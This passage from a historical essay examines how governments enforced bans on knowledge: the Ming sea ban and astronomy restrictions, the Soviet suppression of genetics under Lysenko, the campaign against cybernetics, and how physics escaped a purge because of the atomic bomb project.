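Parts of Guangdong reopened in 1669, but the evacuation policy as a whole lasted until 1683, when a Qing fleet defeated the Zhengs and the government took Taiwan. According to *Haijin*, an encyclopedia article on the sea bans, the Qing then opened coastal ports to foreign trade. Unlike the Ming, they relaxed the ban because they no longer needed it. The evacuation probably weakened the Zhengs, but the Qing still needed a naval war to defeat them. The Qing had to maintain the evacuation for only 22 years, so it is poor evidence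 that a ruler could have kept the coast empty for generations.

### The ban on private astronomy

The Ming also restricted the study of astronomy. A Chinese emperor claimed to rule with Heaven's approval, and his astronomers looked for signs of its opinion in eclipses and the movements of the planets. In 1387, according to *Islamic Astronomy in the Service of Yuan and Ming Monarchs* (Shi, 2014), the Hongwu emperor announced that the moon and Venus would pass in front of a group of stars called the Kings four times that year. He used this to threaten several of his sons, whom he accused of murder and kidnapping. At least three of the passages had not yet happened, so his astronomers must have calculated them. A subject who could make the same calculations might use them against the emperor or point out his astronomers' mistakes.

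The law treated *tianwen*, the reading of omens in the sky, differently from *li*, the mathematics of the calendar. *Doors Open and Shut* (2016), a set of conference slides, quotes the writer Shen Defu, who wrote that the early Ming government outlawed the study of omens, sent people who practised calendar mathematics to the frontier and executed those who devised their own calendars. But Shen lived some 200 years later. The Ming legal code set a lighter penalty for the private study of omens, a hundred blows with a heavy stick, and rewarded the informer with ten taels (ounces) of silver.

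The government's clearest ban was on unauthorised calendars. *Chinese Hereditary Mathematician Families of the Astronomical Bureau, 1620-1850* (Chang 2015) reproduces the cover of the official calendar for 1541, which carries a warning that anyone who pirated it would be put to death and that informers would receive fifty taels. The order protected a state monopoly on a product that almost every household used, and officials could enforce it without finding out what people were studying at home.

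Enforcement against scholars seems to have been weak by the end of the sixteenth century. *Doors Open and Shut* reports that the scholar Xing Yunlu went to prison in 1597 for private practice, but in the official history of the dynasty the minister of rites defends him, saying that the calendar was a proper subject for scholars and that the law forbade only false talk about omens. The court later summoned Xing to Beijing to help reform the calendar. In 1600 the Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci wrote that China forbade the unauthorised study of mathematics on pain of death, but that nobody obeyed the law any longer. Government astronomers had made the subject easier to study. In 1477 Bei Lin, a vice-director of the Astronomical Bureau in Nanjing, printed a set of Islamic astronomical tables in Chinese, and Shi reports that they reached readers across the country.

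The government's rules for its own astronomers probably did more harm. In 1373 Hongwu ordered the families who worked in the Bureau to stay there permanently. Their descendants could learn only astronomy and calendar mathematics, and he threatened to banish any who did not learn them. Since these families trained their own successors, the court did not maintain a separate college of mathematics, although earlier dynasties had. When a student astronomer retired at sixty, a son by his first wife could take his place.

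This produced plenty of astronomers but few who could improve the calendar. A rule of 1570 provided food stipends for 240 student astronomers, including 50 in the Muslim section. Under the Qing, the Bureau had about as many officials as before but managed with only 66 students. In 1629, after the Bureau again failed to predict a solar eclipse correctly, Ge Fongnian and other officials explained that they used essentially the same method as the previous dynasty. They said they had not changed it in 260 years because they "dared not and could not do so".

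The ban does not fully explain this. *Doors Open and Shut* counts the people whom the official histories name as contributors to mathematical astronomy. Between 206 BCE and 420 CE there were 117, or 19 per century, and 64% of them worked outside the Bureau. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907) there were 36, or 12 per century. A few families had come to dominate the Bureau before the Tang government introduced its own bans. Ambitious young men under the Ming also had a strong reason to study the Confucian classics instead, because the examinations for government office rewarded knowledge of them. Many would have neglected astronomy even if it had been entirely legal.

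Some of the hereditary astronomers were open to change. In 1611 Zhou Ziyu, from one of the leading Bureau families, recommended that the court have the Jesuits' astronomical books translated. The court took another eighteen years to set up a department for this. When the Qing took Beijing in 1644, they put the Jesuit Johann Adam Schall in charge of the Bureau. Chang finds that hereditary families learned the European methods willingly as long as the government rewarded them. In this case the knowledge came back from outside China because the rulers needed a better calendar, as Yoshimune later did in Japan.

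### How much one ruler could enforce

The sea ban is the best test of the single-ruler view in Ming China, because the orders were real, they applied to the whole coast and people plainly wanted to trade. It counts against the view. The emperor had no rival within China, but he depended on local officials whose interests differed from his. A magistrate who tolerated smugglers protected them much as a neighbouring prince might have in Europe.

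Supporters of the view could reasonably reply that the test is unfair, because overseas trade always involves people beyond the ruler's reach. Wang Zhi, for example, could not have built up his fleet without a base in Japan. But this defence means that the region under one ruler must include everyone who might buy the banned goods or shelter those who deal in them. Ming China didn't meet that condition, and Japan came closer only because it also closed its own borders.

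The end of the voyages supports the narrower claim that a single ruler can end a project only a government can afford, perhaps for a long time. Unlike Columbus, Zheng He had no other patron to turn to when the court stopped paying. Smaller, cheaper activities are harder to stop. Merchants in Fujian were sending out their own ships while officials in Beijing were keeping the great fleets from sailing again.

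## Soviet genetics, banned from 1948 to 1964

In August 1948 the Communist Party banned genetics in favour of the ideas of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and within a few months research and teaching in the field had stopped almost everywhere in the Soviet Union. The party could do this because the state paid geneticists' salaries, owned their laboratories and ran the journals that printed their papers. Unlike Ming merchants, who could build their own ships if they had enough money, geneticists could not set up their own institutes. Some had laboratories of their own again by 1957, but genetics did not fully return until the party removed Nikita Khrushchev, Lysenko's last protector, in October 1964.

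### What Lysenko claimed about heredity

Geneticists of the 1930s held that parents pass on traits through genes, physical units on the chromosomes in each cell. Genes sometimes mutate, but not in response to what the organism needs, and a plant that survives a cold spring does not produce hardier seed as a result. A breeder who wants hardier wheat therefore has to cross varieties, pick out the best offspring and repeat this for years.

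Lysenko denied that genes existed. He believed that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings, and that a farmer could therefore "retrain" a winter wheat into a spring wheat by growing it in different conditions. He also rejected statistics, which other agronomists used to tell a real improvement from luck. He called his doctrine Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a celebrated fruit breeder who had recently died. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) says that Michurin's main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's doctrine.

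Lysenko made his name with vernalisation, chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. The effect is real, but botanists in the United States, Russia and Germany who had studied it before him had not seen it raise yields. In 1929 four Soviet specialists called the method promising and advised thorough tests before farms took it up. In 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it anyway. By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took far too much labour and could reduce germination, and Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies.

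Officials had reason to want quick results. Forced collectivisation and grain seizures had badly damaged farming, and about 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Lysenko offered new crop varieties in two or three years, rather than the four or five that geneticists offered. He also impressed some people who met him. *Why dogma into science won't go*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the historian Nils Roll-Hansen, quotes an early visitor who thought Lysenko "fearless and undoubtedly talented" as an experimenter, though uneducated and extremely egotistical.

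### Arrests before the ban

Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, at first helped Lysenko. Vavilov had travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeding, and was president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. When the commissar for agriculture asked him to support Lysenko's work, he did so in good faith. The government dismissed Vavilov as president in 1935. Lysenko took the post in 1938, after the secret police had shot Vavilov's successor and two deputies. The police shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938.

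In 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was trying to give the impression that the state persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940. According to Memorial University's *History of Soviet Genetics*, he received a death sentence in July 1941 and died of starvation in captivity in January 1943. By 1941 Lysenko's followers had taken over almost all the genetics research institutes, though geneticists kept their positions in universities and a few laboratories (Krementsov 1996, *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics*).

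Genetics stayed legal until 1948. Schools and universities taught it, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko. According to Soyfer (2001), in *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science*, Lysenko began claiming in 1934 that genetics was hostile to communism, so he argued this for fourteen years before he got a ban. Like the guilds in Mokyr's account, he could attack his rivals but needed the ruler to outlaw them. The arrests probably made the ban easier to enforce, because they removed several of the people best able to resist it and showed the others what could happen to them.

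### The geneticists' recovery, 1945–47

The war gave the surviving geneticists an opportunity, because the government now wanted American and British goodwill and encouraged scientists to write to colleagues abroad. Krementsov found that, in the archives of the state society for foreign cultural relations, the file of scientific letters between Soviet and American scientists from 1936 to 1940 has 130 pages, while the correspondence for 1943 alone fills several thousand.

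In May 1945 the geneticist Anton Zhebrak went to San Francisco as a Belorussian delegate to the conference that founded the United Nations. He used the trip to ask American geneticists for help against Lysenko. He may have had permission, since he had discussed genetics with Molotov a few weeks earlier. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-trained geneticist at Columbia University, had already begun translating one of Lysenko's books into English, and he finished the translation that August. He and his colleague Leslie Dunn expected American biologists to judge the book badly and thereby help Lysenko's opponents in Moscow. Western journals published about fifty articles on Soviet genetics, and the reviewers kept politics out of them to avoid provoking the Soviet authorities. Geneticists also sent books, journals and live stocks of fruit flies to the Soviet Union, partly through diplomats.

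This worked for about two years. The Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body, elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin a corresponding member in December 1946 over Lysenko's objections. Zhebrak became president of the Belorussian academy in May 1947. That spring about eighty speakers addressed a national genetics conference in Moscow, the first since 1932. Lysenko's allies sent two letters of complaint in 1946 to the party's Central Committee, which answered neither.

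Krementsov concludes that the party leadership probably had no special bias against genetics at that time, and that it decided such matters according to its foreign and domestic needs. When the Cold War replaced the wartime alliance, the geneticists' American friends became a liability. Borinskaya and her colleagues think instead that Lysenko was bound to win. Another famine after the war had killed about 2 million people, and Stalin believed that plants could inherit acquired traits. Late in 1946 he gave Lysenko 200 grams of branching wheat seed. Lysenko eventually promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare from it, about twenty times the usual yield. In October 1947 Lysenko asked for official measures against the geneticists, and within days Stalin replied that Michurin's concept was the only scientific one.

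The Cold War and the famine explain why Stalin acted in 1948 better than his own opinion about heredity does. His reply shows that he had such an opinion, but he presumably held it in 1946 too, when the party ignored Lysenko's allies and geneticists were gaining posts.

### The session of August 1948

About 700 people attended the session of the agricultural academy that opened in Moscow on 31 July 1948. Stalin had given instructions for it and reviewed Lysenko's speech in advance. The speech took up the whole first day, and on the second the participants visited Lysenko's experimental station to see the branching wheat. In the debate, only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics or asked for free discussion. Some of the eight still believed that the party would not settle a scientific question. Two warned that a ban would harm farming, and a third pointed out that farmers had sown millions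 of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists.

In his closing statement on 7 August, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his speech. Three of the eight recanted at once and four more later. Only Iosif Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations, refused. The party expelled him, and it took him about ten years to return to science. By the end of the month the authorities had printed 200,000 copies of the proceedings.

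### How the party enforced the ban

Two days after the session closed, the Central Committee's secretariat began to intervene in the main colleges of agriculture and biology. On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine or had failed to educate students in its spirit. He also told universities to rebuild their courses around the doctrine. Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, including two on Darwinism, and destroyed mutant strains and other research material.

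Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, who lost their posts in the autumn of 1948 alone. Borinskaya and colleagues quote his estimate that several thousand people were affected after the session. That figure is less exact and includes people who were only demoted or lost leading positions, so it isn't a count of dismissed geneticists.

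The Academy of Sciences lost fewer people than the universities. Its president was the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother. He wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful", but he publicly accepted Lysenko's ideas, and in return the party let him carry out the purge of the Academy himself.

Many biologists had to renounce their views in public. Sergei Chetverikov, a founder of Soviet genetics, resigned his university post instead, saying that no geneticist would believe him if he gave up the subject. The zoologist Yuri Polyansky, whom Lysenko had attacked at the session, recalled in 1987 that people feared breaking under torture and incriminating their friends more than they feared for themselves. At least three biologists killed themselves.

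The Soviet ban on genetics was the tightest of the bans because the state controlled so much of what geneticists needed. A Japanese farmer kept his gun at home and a Fujian merchant owned his boat, but a geneticist needed fly stocks, trial fields, microscopes and students, and officials could take all of them away with a few orders. Geneticists had no private universities to move to, no independent journals to publish in and no easy way to leave the country. Officials also knew who they were, because they had published under their own names.

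Lysenko's followers had a strong motive to help enforce the ban, because each dismissal opened up a post. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow University and the department of Darwinism at Leningrad. These followers watched their colleagues more closely than any ministry could have, and they understood enough biology to recognise genetics.

Not every science was equally vulnerable to these methods. Siegelbaum cautions in *Lysenkoism in Biology* that what happened to genetics was less typical of the relationship between Soviet science and ideology than people often think. The party also needed a rival group ready to take over.

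### Where genetics survived

Plant breeders could hide genetics by giving it another name. Pavel Lukyanenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a productive wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the 1948 session he said his work followed Michurinist biology, and he went on to breed high-yielding semi-dwarf wheat while Lysenko was in power. Officials could see how well the wheat grew but not which theory had guided the breeder's choice of parent plants, and they had little reason to ask because the country needed the grain.

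Physicists and chemists, whom the government needed for its nuclear weapons, sheltered other biologists. *The pushback against state interference in science* (Ptushenko, 2021) describes how scientists in these fields helped to rehabilitate genetics by writing to the authorities, publishing articles and giving lectures on the forbidden science, and setting up laboratories "under the cover of nuclear physics". The cover was plausible because radiation causes mutations, and the government needed to know how its bomb tests and reactors affected living things. Lysenko didn't believe in genes, so he could hardly explain how radiation damaged them.

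The physicists pushed hard for genetics, as the minutes of the presidium, the Academy of Sciences' governing board, show. Ichikawa, in *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, reports that the presidium decided in June 1956 to set up a laboratory of radiation genetics, which Dubinin later led. That October five prominent physicists, including Igor Tamm and Pyotr Kapitsa, tried and failed to postpone the re-election of the Academy's president because Dubinin still had no institute. In March 1957 Kapitsa told the presidium that biologists, not physicists, would decide a future war, and that the country needed an institute of radiation genetics by whatever means. In June the presidium approved an Institute of Cytology and Genetics at Novosibirsk, in Siberia, with Dubinin as its director.

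The chemist Nikolai Semenov also helped, taking Rapoport, the geneticist who had refused to recant, into his Institute of Chemical Physics. In 1958, the Institute of Atomic Energy began setting up a radiobiology department where biologists could study the molecules of heredity. The institute's director, Igor Kurchatov, had led the Soviet bomb project, and the minister in charge of the nuclear weapons industry supported the department.

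The Novosibirsk institute studied far more than radiation. A report from December 1958 lists 23 laboratories, only two of them with "radiation" in their names. The others covered subjects such as nucleic acids, hybrid plants, cancer and viruses. Conditions were poor at first. Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia* describes a whole department, with its cytologists, biochemists and physicists, working in three rooms.

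Lysenko's allies noticed, and in January 1959 a party commission that included several of them came to Siberia and argued that the institute should make room for Michurinist biology. Mikhail Lavrentyev, the mathematician who ran the Academy's Siberian branch, objected that space was short. When one member called the institute's approach "methodologically incorrect", Lavrentyev asked whether there might be more than one way to get more sugar from a beet. The commission left without closing the institute. Khrushchev denounced Dubinin before the Central Committee that July, and Dubinin soon lost his post. Another geneticist, Dmitri Belyaev, replaced him, and the work continued.

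Some people also studied genetics at home. The mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov invited Dubinin and other biologists to a private circle for his two daughters, who wanted to become biologists. The circle later got the daughters into trouble at Moscow University. According to Ichikawa, it also helped convince Lyapunov that ending Lysenko's hold on biology was the most important task facing Soviet science.

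Lyapunov was one of the people behind the "letter of three hundred", a protest that scientists sent to the party leadership in 1955. Three biologists, Vladimir Aleksandrov, Daniil Lebedev and Yuri Olenov, wrote it and collected signatures. Ichikawa reports 297 signatures, while Borinskaya and colleagues say that more than 300 people signed. The signatories, who included the physicists Lev Landau and Tamm and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes, demanded an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. Fear of punishment had clearly weakened since 1948, when eight people spoke up and seven of them backed down. The party removed Lysenko as president of the agricultural academy, but he stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. The public could not read the letter until *Pravda* printed it in 1989.

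Because the ban weakened in stages, its effective life depends on which activity one counts.

| Activity | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Criticism of Lysenko's theories in a scientific journal | 1952 |
| Lectures on genetics at Leningrad University | 1955 |
| Genetics laboratories in physics institutes | 1956–57 |
| A separate genetics institute, at Novosibirsk | 1957 |
| Publication of a genetics textbook | 1963 |
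| Genetics in ordinary school and university courses | After October 1964 |
| A national genetics conference | 1965 |
| Open discussion of how the ban had come about | Mid-1980s or later |

The ban lasted about nine years for leading researchers with powerful friends and sixteen for ordinary biology students. The early genetics laboratories were exempt because the state permitted research on radiation, and geneticists used that permission to revive the rest of genetics.

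### Why the ban outlived Stalin and fell with Khrushchev

Stalin's support for Lysenko was weakening before he died. In 1951 the party expelled Prezent, and in 1952 Stalin allowed the *Botanical Journal* to publish an attack on Lysenko's theory of how species arise. By then Stalin had also received reports of Lysenko's failures. Borinskaya and her colleagues see these as signs that Lysenko was about to fall from favour, but nothing more had happened when Stalin died in March 1953.

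Khrushchev inherited a crisis in farming, and Lysenko offered him cheap ways to raise yields. His new methods of treating seeds and breeding cows cost far less than a new fertiliser plant. So Khrushchev kept supporting Lysenko, most openly from 1957, even as he relaxed censorship and released political prisoners. Genetics could have helped to improve harvests, but Khrushchev believed that Lysenko would improve them sooner.

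The ban made this mistake harder to correct. Lysenko's critics had lost the posts where they could have tested his claims, and his followers controlled much of the agricultural research that would have shown whether his methods worked. Khrushchev still had plenty of warnings, but he chose to trust Lysenko. Researchers and farm workers who had seen the methods fail sent the authorities a great many letters, and some of Khrushchev's own nuclear scientists had signed the protest of 1955.

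In Mokyr's terms, Lysenko had needed to persuade only one person at a time, and he had persuaded two rulers in a row. So he had nobody to turn to when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. The new leaders had not staked their reputations on his promises, and within months they let genetics back into teaching and research. Ichikawa dates the end of the Lysenkoists' dominance over biology to 1965. The return was quick partly because the physicists had prepared for it. There was already an institute with trained staff and a recent textbook, so the government did not have to rebuild genetics from nothing.

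### Recovery and damage

Lysenko's followers kept many of their jobs after he fell. They still ran the agricultural academy and departments in agricultural colleges, where they trained new supporters. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was the academy's president from 1965 to 1978. Lysenko's network also damaged biology teaching in schools. Weiner and Samokish's *Beneath any criticism* traces this damage through the career of a Kazan schoolteacher who rose between 1956 and 1965 to edit the national journal for biology teachers.

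Soviet genetics had been a strong field before the ban. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who later won a Nobel Prize, spent about four years at Vavilov's institute in the 1930s. After 1948 a generation of students learned no genetics, and Lysenko's doctrine spread to neighbouring fields. In 1950 official meetings praised Olga Lepeshinskaya, who claimed to have seen cells form out of unstructured living matter. In December 1957 the biophysicist Gleb Frank told the Academy's presidium that the country was far behind in studying living tissue at the molecular level. Lysenko was not responsible for all of the lag. Frank also complained that too little research was done with electron microscopes, and another official reported that sanitary inspectors had closed many laboratories because they lacked radiation protection equipment.

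The harm to farming is harder to estimate, because collectivisation, war and drought affected the same harvests. Lysenko's methods wasted labour and seed, and the branching wheat never produced the yields he promised. But the famines of 1932–33 and 1946–47 came before the ban, so it cannot have caused them. Farmers also kept sowing varieties that geneticists had bred, and breeders like Lukyanenko developed new ones. The ban probably harmed agriculture most by leaving some breeders too poorly trained or too frightened to produce better crops, a loss that cannot be measured from harvest figures.

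Genetics flourished outside the Soviet Union during the ban. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick described the double-helix structure of DNA, which made it obvious even to people outside biology that Lysenko was wrong to deny any material basis for heredity. Soviet scientists could learn the new molecular biology from foreign journals instead of discovering it themselves. They depended less on foreigners for older parts of genetics, because Dubinin, Rapoport and other experts from before the ban were still alive and able to teach. Sixteen years was too short for the knowledge to die out at home, but after a fifty-year ban Soviet scientists would have depended far more on foreign laboratories.

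Stalin's influence over biology also weakened with distance, even among his allies. Almost all the socialist countries required schools to teach Lysenko's doctrine, but East German biologists largely rejected it. Hungarian scientists began criticising it in 1953, and the Polish press stopped publishing articles in its favour after 1956. It lasted until the mid-1960s in Romania, about as long as in the Soviet Union.

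The Soviet authorities allowed genetics again before they allowed people to discuss the ban. Borinskaya and colleagues say that a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, while *Human genetics in troubled times and places* dates the end of such restrictions to around 1990. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the affair that readers passed around in secret copies because no Soviet publisher could print it. After it came out in English, the authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later barred him from returning home from a research visit to London.

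## Soviet cybernetics and physics, and what the state needed

The Communist Party never issued an order against cybernetics, although popular histories often list it with genetics among the sciences that Stalin banned. Soviet newspapers and journals attacked cybernetics for about five years, while the government paid for some of the first computers in Europe. Philosophers attacked modern physics in the same period, but it suffered far less than genetics. The usual explanation is that Stalin needed modern physics to build an atomic bomb.

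### A press campaign without a decree

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener popularized cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in a 1948 book. He and his colleagues thought that machines, bodies and societies all regulate themselves by negative feedback, detecting how far they are from a target and acting to reduce the gap. A thermostat regulates temperature this way, and so does a person's body when it sweats. Cyberneticians also compared the brain to a digital computer, because a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a switch is either on or off.

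Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) traces the Soviet attacks to a January 1950 cover of *Time*, which showed an American computer with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists needed material for anti-American articles, and that May Boris Agapov, the science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, published a scornful piece on the subject.

Philosophers and psychologists soon joined in. Gerovitch (2001) describes their charges in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*. They called cybernetics mechanistic because it reduced life and society to machinery, and idealistic because it treated information as separate from matter. They also called it reactionary, as a means of replacing class-conscious workers with obedient machines, and imperialist, because it helped the American military build remote-controlled weapons. A Soviet philosophical dictionary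 of 1954 defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience.

Most of these critics had probably not read Wiener, since only a few English copies of his book circulated in the country. Gerovitch (2001), in *Russian Scandals*, compares the campaign to a parlour game in which a message changes as players whisper it round a circle.

Historians can cite a decree against genetics with a date and a penalty, but nobody has produced one against cybernetics. The campaign against it still deterred people. The Russian translation of Wiener's book came out ten years after the original. The editor who published Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", a founding work on how to measure information, renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and denounced cybernetics in the preface. Engineers wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information".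 In 1951 a colleague advised the computer designer Sergei Lebedev to avoid the term "logical operations", because logic was a subject for philosophers.

These changes did engineers fairly little harm. Most of the Western technical works that Soviet publishers chose to translate appeared in Russian within two years, without the passages on thinking machines. The campaign did more harm to biologists, psychologists and economists, who might have used computers or models of feedback in their work. If the campaign counts as a ban on those wider uses, the ban was in effect for about five years, from 1950 to 1955.

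### Computers for the military

The government ordered its first large computers in January 1950, four months before Agapov's article. A secret decree assigned the work to two teams, one at the Academy of Sciences and one at the ministry for machine-building. Stalin asked for the decree to include the names of the people responsible.

Lebedev was already building a smaller machine, the MESM, in Kiev with 12 designers and 15 technicians. They finished it in December 1951, and it was the first working computer in continental Europe that stored its own program. Mathematicians who worked on nuclear weapons and missiles made long trips from Moscow to use it. Lebedev's laboratory in Moscow, which had almost 150 staff by April 1952, then built the larger BESM for the Academy, while the ministry built a rival called the STRELA.

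Weapons designers used most of the time on both computers. Georgy Grechko, later a cosmonaut, worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s and recalled that the bomb designers had it by day and the rocket designers by night, which left perhaps five minutes for the astronomers and half an hour for the chemical industry.

The critics of cybernetics did not object to any of this. They praised the computer as a "real scientific and technical achievement" and attacked only the comparisons between machines and people. Computer specialists encouraged this distinction. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called the comparison with the brain "totally absurd". They may have believed it, but they also wanted money, and they pointed out that the Americans had 11 large computers running and 10 more on the way, while the Soviet Union had three under construction.

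Gerovitch describes this as a common strategy among Soviet scientists in the early 1950s. They divided a Western theory into a core of neutral facts and a philosophical shell, then let the ideologists condemn the shell while they kept using the core. This worked well for calculating missile trajectories, but it was much less useful to anyone who wanted to study the brain as a computer, because the ideologists had condemned that whole subject.

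Military demand also restricted civilian computing, which makes the campaign's own effect hard to measure. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, head of a university computing department, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. The censors blocked it for two years, although he had used only published sources, and the party then allowed it to appear only as a classified book. In 1954 two engineers at Moscow's Energy Institute, where a copy of Wiener's book had circulated, argued for wider uses of computers. One of them, Nikolai Matiukhin, wanted to use computers for economic planning. In 1957, when cybernetics was already respectable, both men moved to military projects, one on radar and the other on air defence. They spent the rest of their careers on such work, so the end of the campaign did not free them to do what they had proposed.

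### How cybernetics became official

The campaign ended after Stalin's death. In 1955 the journal *Problems of Philosophy* published a defence of cybernetics by Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov. Sobolev was in charge of the mathematics for nuclear weapons at the Institute of Atomic Energy and could requisition almost anything, including vacuum tubes other laboratories could not get. Kitov had written a report on Western computing that led the Ministry of Defence to set up three computing centres. Lyapunov was the mathematician who had held a private genetics circle for his daughters. Philosophers could not easily accuse Sobolev and Kitov of serving American imperialism, because both were helping to arm the Soviet Union against the United States.

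That October, Soviet delegates at a conference in West Germany announced that their country had built high-speed digital computers. The Academy founded a council on cybernetics in 1959 under Axel Berg, an engineer and vice-admiral who had been deputy minister of defence in charge of radar. In 1961 the party listed cybernetics in its new programme among the sciences that would help build communism, and the press began to call computers "machines of communism".

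Other scientists then used the label for protection, including geneticists, who worked on "cybernetic biology", and linguists and physiologists who had been at odds with the official schools in their fields. According to *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*, an encyclopedia article, Berg drew up a plan in 1962 to extend his council to "practically all of Soviet science", but many of its researchers received the plan coldly. Once officials approved of the word, people could use it without wanting to reform anything, and the publisher's summary of Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* describes cybernetics as a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s.

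### The physics conference that never met

Soviet philosophers used "idealism" for any view that makes mind more basic than matter. Some of them found it in the theory of relativity, in which the time between two events depends on how the observer is moving. They also found it in quantum mechanics, because on the standard interpretation an electron has no definite position until someone measures it. A group of physicists at Moscow University, rivals of the physicists at the Academy, adopted the same arguments.

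The dispute became public early in 1948, when the physicist Moisei Markov published an article defending Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity. Bohr held that physicists need to describe an electron both as a wave and as a particle, although no single experiment can show it fully as both. According to *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov 1996), Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, had encouraged Markov to write the article after sounding out the party's propaganda officials. The philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov accused Markov of idealism. In June the journal's editor printed letters that mostly supported Markov. But in August Lysenko defeated the geneticists, which gave the critics of modern physics an example to follow.

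The Ministry of Higher Education and the Academy then planned a national conference for 1949. According to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, they invited 600 physicists and intended the conference to reject both theories for good. It never took place. In the usual story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, saved physics by telling Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the project for Stalin, that the bomb depended on both theories.

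The planning of the conference is well documented. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) cites speeches from the preparatory meetings that survive in a state archive. The evidence for Kurchatov's conversation with Beria is much more indirect. In one version, which Ludwik Kowalski posted to a physics mailing list, the nuclear physicist Eduard Kruglyakov says he heard the story from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy. Golovin told him that Beria had suggested a purge, Kurchatov had objected, and Beria had reported this to Stalin. Golovin was close enough to Kurchatov to have heard about it from him, but he was recalling it long afterwards and may well have wanted people to remember his chief as the man who rescued physics.

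Gerovitch tells the story cautiously, writing that the Academy's physicists "reportedly" prevented a purge by pointing to the bomb, and that the bomb "may have played" a decisive part. Records of meetings at the physics institutes suggest a more gradual process. The accusers were poor philosophers, and they switched from accusing physicists of idealism to accusing them of grovelling before foreign science. The authorities did not want to harm physics and supported only the second charge. Physicists and officials may then have agreed to drop the conference without any dramatic warning from Kurchatov.

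The broader claim that the bomb protected physics has better support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the conference would have disrupted the project at a critical time. Vizgin concludes that physicists used the "nuclear shield" repeatedly in the 1940s and 1950s and saved their field from the fate of biology. The attacks continued, however. In 1952 the Academy's own press published a collection, which Maksimov helped to edit, of essays critical of modern physics. The physicist Vladimir Fock answered early in 1953 with an article in *Problems of Philosophy* against "ignorant criticism". Pechenkin, who has studied the campaigns in physics and chemistry, finds that they did not seriously damage research, though they encouraged conformity and narrowed what people studied.

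### How exempted experts protected others

A ruler with armed rivals has a strong reason to exempt the experts he needs to build weapons. The exemption also gives those experts influence, because he has to give them money and staff and listen to what they say they need. By the end of 1948, the agency that ran the Soviet bomb project employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers, and had research contracts with more than 100 institutions. Its leading scientists had access to ministers, which botany professors lacked.

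The exempted experts did not use this influence to help others straight away. In 1952 Lebedev and Keldysh protected computing by disowning cybernetics, and physicists gave geneticists most of their help after Stalin died. While the danger was greatest, exempted experts had good reason to protect their own field and leave others to defend themselves. They could help much more once the risk had fallen, because by then they had institutes where people from other fields could work.

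### Why the need for grain did not save genetics

The state needed grain as well as bombs, and geneticists could help breed better crops. If rulers exempted every science they needed, Stalin would have exempted genetics too.

Stalin thought Lysenko's methods could replace genetics. The Moscow University physicists who attacked relativity had no other way to build a bomb, and the Americans had already built one using the standard theories. A ruler's need for a result therefore protects a science only if he believes he cannot get the result without it.

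Stalin could also go on believing Lysenko for a long time because failures in farming were slow to show and easy to explain away. It took several harvests to test a new method of growing wheat, and after each bad one Lysenko could blame the weather or his enemies. A bomb built on bad physics, by contrast, would have failed when it was tested, in front of the people who had paid for it. Errors in a missile's trajectory could come to light even before launch, because two computing centres independently calculated the most important trajectories.

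This explanation fits physics, computing and genetics, but not linguistics. Like Lysenko's theory, Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine on language" was home-grown, had revolutionary credentials and dominated its field. In June 1950 Stalin himself helped to overthrow it in favour of the comparative methods that linguists used abroad. No weapon depended on the result, and a bad theory of language would not have caused any failure that a ruler could see.

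Kojevnikov thinks that no clear principle determined who won these disputes. He compares them to games with fixed rules and an open result, in which scholars brought their quarrels to the party and competed for its support. Lysenko did this skillfully. He complained to Stalin over the head of the official who supervised science, and he prepared the 1948 session in secret, so most of his critics were absent. The opponents of modern physics had to plan their conference jointly with the Academy, where many of their targets worked. Physicists might therefore have had a better chance of winning than geneticists even if the state had not needed an atomic bomb.

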